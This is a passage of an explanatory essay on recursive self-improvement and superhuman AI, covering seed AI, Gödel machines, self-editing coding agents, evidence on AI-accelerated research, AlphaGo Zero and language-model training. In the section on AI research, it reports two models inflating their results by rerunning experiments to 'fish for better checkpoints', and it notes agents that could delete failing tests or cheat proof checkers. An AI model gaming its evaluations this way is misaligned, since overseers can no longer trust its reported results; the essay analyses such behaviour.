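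A third participant replied that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The school method for multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers takes about a billion multiplications. A more complicated method takes roughly a quarter as many, and methods that are even better in theory are far more complicated. The best algorithms for intelligence might likewise be long, messy and hard to prove anything about, even if a machine could learn them from data.

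Legg's theorem supports the third participant. The ideal predictor has a short definition, but any computable predictor that approaches its power must be complex. A simple theory may still explain what such predictors have in common and how much computing they need. Leike and Hutter's result shows that the definition is also less simple than it looks, because it depends on a choice of language.

If intelligence were like momentum, a researcher might derive a powerful design from a short theory and go straight from a machine far less capable than people to one far more capable. If it is more like fitness, engineers will have to search for good designs, which makes gradual improvement more likely. But the search doesn't have to start from the human brain or pass through a machine with the human range of abilities.

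## Whether self-improvement can begin below human level

If engineers have to search for good designs, a machine could do some of the searching. If it were good enough at improving AI, it could help build a better version of itself without matching people at conversation, law or housework, and acquire those abilities later. It might then go from well below the human range of abilities to well above it without ever being roughly equal to people.

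### Seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky called a machine of this kind a *seed AI*. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines it as an artificial general intelligence that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. It would probably start with minimal intelligence and reach human-equivalent or greater reasoning after many rewrites. "General" here describes the kind of system, so a seed AI can be general before it reaches human level.

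Yudkowsky argued that discoveries help people make further discoveries, but nobody has rewritten the human brain, which is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. A program that could rewrite itself would be able to improve its own ability to make improvements.

*Human AI to superhuman*, a 1998 mailing-list message that is apparently Yudkowsky's, predicts that a seed AI would advance by "sharp snaps and bottlenecks". The process continues only if each gain in intelligence makes possible another gain large enough to sustain it. Suppose each improvement leads to another one *k* times as large. If *k* is 0.5, all the improvements together add up to twice the first one, and if *k* is 0.9, to ten times the first. If *k* is 1.1, the total grows without limit, and the fiftieth improvement is more than a hundred times as large as the first.

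In a real program, *k* would fall as the program used up the easy improvements and might rise again when the program learned something new. The message places the first bottleneck below human intelligence, so even in this early argument a seed AI would get stuck before it equalled people. If its makers then added hardware or ideas, the next jump might take it past human level without stopping there.

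Yudkowsky later treated the value of *k* as the central question. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he calls it the return on cognitive reinvestment and notes that few people had tried to analyse Good's intelligence explosion formally.

Hall (2007) recalls in *Self-improving AI* that self-improvement was on the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, and that attempts to build a machine that improves itself indefinitely had failed for half a century. Critics called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". These failures show that *k* was below 1 for the programs people had tried, which were all weak by today's standards.

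### How capable the first self-improver must be

Loosemore and Goertzel (2012), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, set the starting point much higher. They hold that an explosion has one absolute prerequisite, a machine that can understand its own design and think imaginatively about how to improve such designs. A machine that could do all the work of a household servant might still be useless in an AI laboratory. Until a machine can do the laboratory's work, they expect "just growth as usual", because the speed and depth of human thought would still limit the pace.

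Simple arithmetic shows where this is right. Suppose that machines do 80% of the work of AI research instantly, and people do the other 20% at their old speed. Research then goes five times as fast, which is well above normal growth, but it can never go faster than that, however good the machines become at their share. A runaway process needs machines that can do nearly all of the work, including the parts that are hardest to automate.

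That still doesn't make human equivalence necessary. If being a good servant and being a good researcher take different abilities, a machine could do everything in an AI laboratory without being able to do housework, and it would start the intelligence explosion just as well. Loosemore and Goertzel exclude such a machine by defining artificial general intelligence to include every form of intelligence that people have. They argue well that the first runaway self-improver must be an expert in AI, but they don't argue that it must be an expert in anything else.

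They would count even a century-long climb to a thousand times the human level as an explosion of sorts. A commentary printed with their chapter discusses whether anything faster is plausible and concludes: "Development? Probably. Explosive development? Who knows?"

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a self-improver that needs no minimum level of general ability. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It works like this:

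1. The machine starts with a program, *p*, that has two parts. One part deals with the world and collects rewards, and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other part searches for proofs.
2. Its makers include a list of axioms, which describe the hardware, the rewards, whatever they know about the environment, and *p* itself.
3. The proof searcher produces pairs. Each pair consists of a small program that would rewrite *p*, and an attempted proof about it.
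4. The searcher looks for a proof that

 *u*(run the rewrite now) > *u*(leave *p* as it is),

 where *u* is the total reward the machine can expect in the rest of its life.
5. When it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may change everything in *p*, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality in step 4 includes the value of waiting, because if the machine leaves *p* alone, *p* will keep searching for better rewrites. Suppose one rewrite would add 5 points of reward but prevent a later one that would add 20. If the machine can expect to find the later one soon, the first rewrite fails the test. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine accepts is better than anything it could expect from continuing to search, as long as its axioms are consistent.

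Some useful proofs are easy, because the machine only has to show which side of the inequality is larger, without calculating either. If a rewrite doubles the speed of one of its subroutines and takes a moment to carry out, it will almost certainly save more time than it takes over a long life. Schmidhuber also imagines a machine that starts with Hutter's AIXI*tl*, in a world where pressing a lever brings the highest possible reward. A short proof can show that it should abandon AIXI*tl*'s enormously long preparations and press the lever.

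More interesting changes are much harder to prove to be improvements, because the proof depends on facts about the world. A new learning method might be better at recognising photographs, but to prove that it will earn more reward, the machine needs axioms about what photographs look like, which nobody knows how to write. Engineers believe in such methods because they have tried them, not because they have proved that they work.

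Schmidhuber named the machine after Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Even with unlimited time, the machine will therefore have to ignore some good rewrites because it cannot prove that they are good.

With limited time it will miss many more. The original searcher tries programs that write proofs, and gives the shorter ones more of its time. If these programs can use 50 different instructions, a particular ten-instruction program gets about one part in 10¹⁷ of the searcher's time. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search takes about 10²⁰ steps, or some 3,000 years at a billion steps a second. An eleventh instruction would multiply the time by 50. The machine can replace its searcher with a faster one, but it has to use the original to find the first proof.

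The Gödel machine shows that, in principle, self-improvement can begin far below human level, with only the narrow skill of proving things about programs. It gives little reason to expect this in practice. AI systems have since become very good at proving theorems, which helps with the search for proofs but doesn't supply the axioms about the world that the machine would also need.

### Replacing proof with trial

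*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) gives up the requirement of proof and tests each rewrite instead. The thing that improves is a *coding agent*, which consists of a language model and the ordinary code that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. The loop has these steps:

1. Start an archive that contains one simple agent.
2. Choose a parent from the archive. Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents, but the weaker ones keep a chance.
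3. Have the parent edit its own code to produce a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks.
5. Add it to the archive if it still works and can still edit code, and otherwise discard it.
6. Go back to step 2.

The archive matters because an agent with a mediocre score may contain an idea that leads to better agents several generations later. A search that always continued from the current best agent would lose that idea.

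The score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test made of repairs to real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents' changes to themselves included better editing tools and ways to review their own solutions. Rewriting an agent is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at the tests should also get better at rewriting itself. The full system beat a version without self-improvement and a version without the archive, which suggests that both helped.

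Unlike proofs, tests can mislead through chance. On a test of 200 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 20% will typically score within about three percentage points of that. If 80 agents all have that success rate, the best of them will score about 27% by luck. A rise to 50% is far too large to be luck, but a loop that keeps the top scorer from every round will also keep some changes that had no effect.

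The system also started with far more ability than a seed of minimal intelligence. It rewrote the code around a language model that a company had trained on an enormous amount of human writing and code, and the first agent could not have edited any code without that model. The system left the model unchanged, and it could not alter the search itself, meaning the archive and the choice of parents.

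Its successors have loosened the second restriction. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can edit the procedure by which it makes its edits, and its performance improved across several kinds of task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, covered by *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, because an agent that programs well can still produce weak descendants. These systems still run on language models that others trained. To improve the models as well, a machine has to do the work of an AI company's researchers.

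### What AI can do in AI research

In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a direct test of whether AI can do that work, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen 2026). Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model, with 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Owen compared their methods with a recent one developed by people, which neither model had seen. In that method, a language model learns from its previous mistakes.

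GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. In their summary of the report, Owen and Bye (2026) say that a generous assessment would give Sol 35%, but that its method made training much slower and the figure falls to 15% when both methods get equal time. Sol also seems to have got its small gain by copying older methods.

Both models exaggerated their results by repeating almost identical training runs, so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Records of their reasoning show that both recognised this, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Such behaviour is a serious problem for any self-improving system that relies on trials, because the trials are of little use if the system learns to exploit luck.

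Two newer models, which probably knew the human method from their training data, did better, but neither fully matched it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reconstruction, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to reconstruct the method and gave up after several bad experiments. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out an idea is still an obstacle, in addition to coming up with one. The test covered only one method and a handful of models, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

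A July 2026 study, discussed in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both.

Agents do much better when a computer can score each attempt immediately. In January 2026, for example, a system called TTT-Discover wrote a version of a small protein-research program that ran over 15% faster than the best human-written versions.

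### Whether progress has sped up

Even if AI can't do research alone, it may help people do it faster. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

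If the pace was 1 before and is 2 now, these figures imply that it would be 1.2 now without AI, so AI speeds up the work by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. To achieve that, AI would have to do 40% of the researchers' work even if it worked instantly. That would be a large contribution from systems that nobody would call human-equivalent.

The estimate is shaky, however, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests and dropping to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Readers also can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

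The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic's models may have begun to improve faster in late 2025 because they got the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI's models got a year earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Coding agents were too weak then to explain that speedup. This explanation fits the public data about as well as METR's does, and the evidence that could decide between them may be in the material Anthropic removed.

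The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. The forecasting company FutureSearch points out that, according to its documentation, Gemini 4 Argon did not reach Google DeepMind's warning levels for either automating or accelerating AI research.

Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities (reported in The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both can be true, since AI may help researchers a good deal without reaching those levels.

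OpenAI published data in November that seem to show a much sharper change. They measure how well 13 of its models, before the later stages of training, predicted OpenAI's own code, which the models had not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, found that the loss, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If these figures are in natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

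gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for this too, arguing that OpenAI had failed for two years to make larger training runs work, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. The data fit this explanation well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the data show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart.

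Prediction loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability, a difference due mostly to reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two such indexes show no sudden change to match the one in the loss. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use longer answers. The seven-fold figure is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's training improved in 2026, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement.

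### Hanson's and Thorstad's objections

Robin Hanson's *The Betterness Explosion* questions whether any single ability could be used to improve itself. Hanson imagines somebody who discovers a general theory of betterness, uses it to improve their own health, wealth and work habits, and then uses those gains to improve the theory. Nobody expects this, because there is no general method of making things better. People improve medicine, farming and bridges by different means. If "intelligence" is also just a name for being good at many different mental tasks, there may be no general method of improving it either.

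In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about where progress comes from. Hanson expects it to come from many small innovations that spread between teams, so that no single machine gets far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thinks a few deep insights into how minds work could let one project advance very far.

The best reply to the betterness parody is to drop the word "intelligence". A self-improving process needs only the ability to make better AI, which is far more definite than betterness because engineers can measure it, for example by how much computation it takes to train a model to a given standard. But Hanson could still be right that improvement comes in small pieces, and companies do copy one another's methods quickly. That would make a lone runaway machine unlikely, though the whole industry could still accelerate.

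In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad attacks the assumptions about growth, arguing that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that the number of researchers needed to keep doubling the density of computer chips at the usual rate had grown more than eighteen-fold since the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that each equal gain in ability often requires multiplying computing power, and that one slow part can hold up the whole process.

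Ideas can become much harder to find, as they did for chips, without stopping a runaway, as long as machines do all the research. The eighteen-fold increase for chips came over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before. The halving series keeps accelerating unless each doubling takes at least twice as much research as the last. With 15% more, the series adds up to 4.7 years instead of 4. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for AI as a whole, and it could be much higher than for chips.

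Thorstad's point about slow parts is harder to answer, because training runs, experiments and factories all take time. Loosemore and Goertzel suggest that a very intelligent experimenter might find quicker experiments, such as tiny-scale tests that avoid waiting for a whole silicon crystal to grow. That will sometimes work, but they admit that nobody can know in advance how often. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. But METR was looking about a year ahead, at a company where people still do much of the work. A bottleneck that limits research to five times its old speed would be hard to notice when research has only doubled in speed.

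### Research skill and general ability

AI research has turned out to require a fairly broad set of skills. Epoch AI has divided it into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Models are strongest at the tasks that resemble programming, and much weaker at choosing a promising question and judging honestly whether the answer is good. Models from some of the companies that built these systems have proved famous mathematical conjectures, so a lack of general cleverness doesn't seem to be the problem. A computer can check a proof at once, whereas testing a new training method takes expensive experiments whose results can depend on luck.

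Narrow skill at AI research has therefore not developed before general ability, contrary to what the idea of a seed AI required. If anything, general ability came first. Language models learned from human writing on every subject, became good programmers, and only then became useful to AI researchers, though still long before they matched people at everything. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

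People and machines now improve AI together, with people doing the work that machines can't. If machines take over the rest of the research, the process could run without human researchers. None of the sixty-odd research tasks Epoch AI lists involves cleaning a toilet or comforting a child, so these machines might still lack many human abilities.

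## Game-playing programs that learned without human examples

Today's self-improving coding agents start from language models trained on human writing. Board games are a cleaner test of whether superhuman skill has to start from human examples, because a program can learn a game from its rules alone and matches can measure how strong it has become.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Lee won 4–1 against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. The program had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. In October 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself (*self-play*), without using any human games.

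### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, which starts with random settings. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a training loop that works like this:

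1. The network proposes moves for the current position.
2. A tree search explores how the game might continue, running 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. It starts with moves to which the network gives a high probability, then concentrates on those that lead to promising positions.
3. The program plays a move, favouring those the search explored most.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
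5. Training brings the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual result.
6. The new network plays 400 games against the best earlier one, and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

Step 5 adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖².

Here *z* is 1 if the player won and −1 if the player lost, and *v* is the network's estimate of *z*. For each move, *p* is the network's probability and π is the share of the search's simulations that went to that move. The last term keeps the network's settings, θ, small to stop the network from merely memorising its games.

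Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search gives them 200, 1,300 and 100 simulations. The moves' shares of the simulations are about 13%, 81% and 6%, so the second move looks much better than the network suggested. The middle term is 1.17, and it would fall to 0.60 if the network's probabilities matched those shares. If the network's estimate was 0.1 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.81.

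The loop works because the search plays much better than the network does alone. The final network's Elo rating is 3,055 without the search and 5,185 with it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. Training passes some of the search's strength to the network, and a better network makes the next search stronger. A new network that was only as good as the old one would pass the test in step 6 by luck about one time in fifty.

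The engineers did supply some knowledge. They gave the program the rules and a way to score finished games, chose a network design suited to a grid, and used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the position in any important way.

### The results

In the first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 specialised processors against AlphaGo Lee's 48.

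A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. Master used nearly the same learning method but started from human games. Human examples were therefore unnecessary for superhuman play, though they had not limited Master to human level.

To compare the two kinds of training, Silver and colleagues trained another network of the same design to predict the moves in human games from an online Go server. It predicted 54.3% of the moves in professional games, while the self-taught network from the three-day run predicted 49.0%. Yet the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of training.

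The self-taught network matched professionals' moves less often than the human-trained network did, but it was better at predicting who would win their games. Its average squared error was 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network and 0.25 for giving both players an even chance in every game.

### Human strength without a human mind

AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly from random play to far above AlphaGo Lee's, so it must have passed through the human range. During the three-day run, the software saved a version of the network about every six minutes. One of those versions was presumably about as strong as Lee Sedol, which meets even the "exactly" reading of human level, but only for Go. Stronger versions soon replaced it. No version was a human-equivalent mind, because none could hold a conversation or add up a bill.

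Its play did not imitate people's either, though the two were similar in places. After three hours it was greedily capturing stones, much as human beginners do. It then discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored some that were previously unknown. But it learned to handle ladders, a simple kind of chase across the board, only late in training, whereas people learn about them in their first lessons.

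DeepMind then generalised the method in AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go by self-play. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, calls it the first program to show that a single program can be both strong and general across games. AlphaZero slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero at Go, even though it didn't use the board's symmetry. Its strength at chess didn't come from calculating faster than Stockfish, the leading conventional program it played. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

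*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's internal activity, although nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers that make it strong.

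The overlap is unsurprising, because any good chess player must protect the king or lose the game. A superhuman machine may therefore share many ideas with people because both face the same problem, even if it did not learn those ideas from people and combines them differently.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

AlphaGo Zero crossed the human range in a day and a half, but computer scientists had been working on these games for decades. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. In 1957 a program had a rating of about 800, and in 2006 one reached 2902, above Garry Kasparov's 2851. By 2020 the best had reached 3558.

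These figures give a rough test of whether progress slows at human level. Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year before reaching the human champion's level and about 47 a year afterwards. The early rating is poorly sourced, and ratings from computer tournaments may not match human ratings exactly, but the figures show no sign of an obstacle at that level.

*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, by AI Impacts, estimates that programs took about 38 years to go from beginner level to champion level. Its end date of 1994 is generous, because the program Chinook never beat the champion, Marion Tinsley, in a match. They drew six games that year before Tinsley withdrew with pancreatic cancer. In 2007, researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Even the strongest program could therefore only draw against a perfect player, so there was less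 room to surpass the human champion in draughts than there turned out to be in Go.

AI took more than 30 years to cross the range of human performance in Go, ending in 2017, according to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). AlphaGo Zero went from beginner-like play to beating AlphaGo Lee in about 33 hours. The first figure includes the time people needed to invent good methods and build fast computers, while the second covers only the learning once they had both.

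AI crossed the range of human performance faster in other fields. In the computer game StarCraft, it took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020). For labelling photographs, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives three years, from 2012 to 2015.

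The three-year figure depends on which people the models are compared with. The beginners were five people, the researchers and some friends, and the expert was one trained labeller with an error rate of 5.1%. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five labellers more thoroughly and used a fairer scoring system in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. No model matched their best labeller until 2020, which would lengthen the crossing to about eight years.

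More recent AI systems have passed human level even faster. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) finds that where models overtook experts on well-defined tests, they often went from well below expert level to at or above it in one or two years. On one set of graduate-level science questions, the best model scored 39% in late 2023, compared with 65% for experts. Models passed the experts about a year later.

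The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* combines many technical and scientific tests and estimates that leading models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in 2025. These dates are approximate because the paper has only two to four scores for most of the human groups.

The chess record therefore gives little reason to expect decades of warning in a new field.

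### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If self-taught programs have ideas that people lack, people might be able to learn some of them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

The researchers first compared the lines of play AlphaZero chose with worse ones it had considered and rejected. From each comparison they calculated a pattern of activity in the network that was stronger in the chosen line, or weaker if the plan was to avoid something, and treated that pattern as a candidate concept.

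Two filters then removed about 98% of the candidate concepts. The first kept only concepts that could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that didn't already know them. The second kept only concepts that fit the patterns in AlphaZero's own games better than the patterns in human games.

Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

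| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight some moves later, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost the game.

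The improvement is encouraging, but the study had only four players and no comparison group that practiced on ordinary puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though they think players of this standard already look for them. The study used only concepts that had passed a test of teachability, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

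The study suggests that a machine's advantage can come from its ideas as well as its speed, and that people can understand some of those ideas once they see them. Such a machine is closer to Vinge's strong superhumanity than a faster copy of a grandmaster would be, but it isn't the incomprehensible intelligence that some writers expect.

### Which real tasks resemble games

One objection is that Go suits this method unusually well. Its rules are fixed and complete, so a program can work out the consequences of a move without trying it in the world. A program can also play games very quickly. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many as AlphaGo Zero did in three days. Every game has a clear winner, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of about its own strength. Silver and colleagues say that their approach applies most directly to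 games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and neither side has hidden information.

The objection is right about many kinds of work, but some valuable tasks share most of these features. A proof checker can determine whether a formal mathematical proof is correct, and programmers can test code and measure its speed. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be scored automatically. However, the score has to be hard to cheat. Unlike a Go program, which can't change the rules, a coding agent can delete a test that it fails.

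Announcing the program in *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) suggested that similar techniques might help with protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. These problems suit the method less well than Go does. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later became very good at predicting the shapes of proteins, but it learned from shapes that biologists had measured, because nobody had a fast, accurate simulation to train it on. A new material that looks good on a computer still has to work in a laboratory.

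Running a company or negotiating a treaty is much less like Go. The rules change, nobody can replay the same year a million times, and people may disagree for decades about whether the result was a success. Self-play alone is therefore unlikely to produce a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which must also surpass people at this kind of work.

AI research falls somewhere in between. A computer can score thousands of small experiments, but their results don't always hold for large models.

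## Language models that exceed people at some tasks and trail them at others

Self-play suits games much better than conversation, law or most of science, so AI companies pursued broad ability by training large neural networks to predict human writing. They then improved the networks with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

This route does depend on people, but on what they have written, not on how their brains work.

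### Two stages of training

In the first stage, developers train the network on an enormous amount of text to predict each word from the words before it. People write about nearly everything, so the network learns something of nearly everything they know, along with their mistakes. If most web pages about a famous person repeat a false story, the best prediction of another page about that person will repeat it too.

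The second stage works like this:

1. Developers give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as an equation to solve, a theorem to prove or a piece of software that has to pass certain tests.
2. The model writes many attempts, usually with a long stretch of reasoning before each answer.
3. The program acts as the grader, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what succeeded.
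4. The developers repeat this with other problems, including harder ones.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much the second stage can add. It trained a model that had gone through only the first stage on problems with checkable answers, without showing it human examples of how to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's score on a difficult mathematics contest for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 71%.

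### How a model can beat the people it learned from

Language models are trained to predict text, which can be harder than writing it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky gives the example of a list in which each line has the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Anyone can write such a list by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. Predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it, which is extremely hard for large numbers. The training task can therefore require more than human ability, though nothing guarantees that a network will reach that level.

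*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed a simpler way for a model that imitates people to outperform them. The researchers trained language models on chess games that people had played on the website Lichess. The models saw only the moves, as text, and did not search ahead. The first model learned from players rated no higher than 1000, the second from players rated up to 1300, and the third from players rated up to 1500. When the researchers had the first two models play the moves with the highest predicted probability, both reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third model was hardly better than the players it learned from.

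This happens because averaging removes errors. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, while the rest split among four worse moves, at 20%, 15%, 15% and 10%. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly and chose moves in the same proportions would find the best move 40% of the time, so it would play like an average member of the group.

The model's users can sharpen its choices with a setting called the *temperature*, *T*. If *p*ᵢ is the learned probability of move *i*, the model plays that move with probability

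*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*).

A temperature of 1 leaves the moves' shares unchanged. At 0.5 the best move's share rises from 40% to 63%, and at 0.1 it rises to 99.9%. At 0.1, then, the model finds the best move almost every time, although most of the players it learned from missed it. In effect, it picks the move those players chose most often, which is the best one because their mistakes are spread across different moves.

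DeepSeek's model also scored higher with voting, rising from 71% to 86.7% when it answered each contest question many times and the researchers counted only its most common answer.

A vote can't correct a mistake that most voters share. If 60% of players make the same mistake in a position, a model at low temperature will make it every time. Zhang and colleagues proved that a low temperature can let a model surpass the players it learned from, but only if their errors differ enough, and they attributed the third model's result to a lack of variety. Even the successful models gained only a few hundred points, and voting among beginners won't produce play at a grandmaster's level.

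Language models also combine what different people know. A model that has learned chemistry from chemists and contract law from lawyers covers more subjects than any of the people it learned from, even if it knows each one less well than the specialists do. Averaging and combining can explain how a model outscores most people on a general exam, but not how one proves theorems that nobody has proved.

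### What a checker adds

In the second stage, the model is rewarded for correct answers, whether or not they resemble anything a person has written. Suppose it solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts. In 5,000 attempts it has a 99.3% chance of at least one success, and training can then make such successes more common. The model may now solve previously hopeless problems once in a thousand attempts, so the process can continue with those.

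The process works only if the model occasionally succeeds. If its chance of success on each attempt were one in a trillion, 5,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail, and training would have nothing to build on. Human text is useful even for training a model to surpass people, because it makes the model good enough for some of its attempts to succeed.

If a person decides which answers earn a reward, training doesn't reward a correct argument that this person can't follow, and it can reward a persuasive wrong one. A proof checker doesn't have this limit. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language in which people and machines write such proofs, and a computer can check each step without information about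 the proof's purpose. Theorems that mathematicians have formalised in this way include the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem.

A model could still cheat by proving a slightly different theorem or by exploiting a bug in the checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks against this. Experts confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. Other people compile the code. Separate tools confirm that the code proves exactly that statement. Finally, several independently written programs, in different programming languages, check the exported proof.

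Passing these checks doesn't make an accompanying written explanation correct. According to Torres's (2026) roundup of mathematical news, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof of a result about fluids that OpenAI announced does not correspond to the written proof.

### Silver and Sutton on learning from experience

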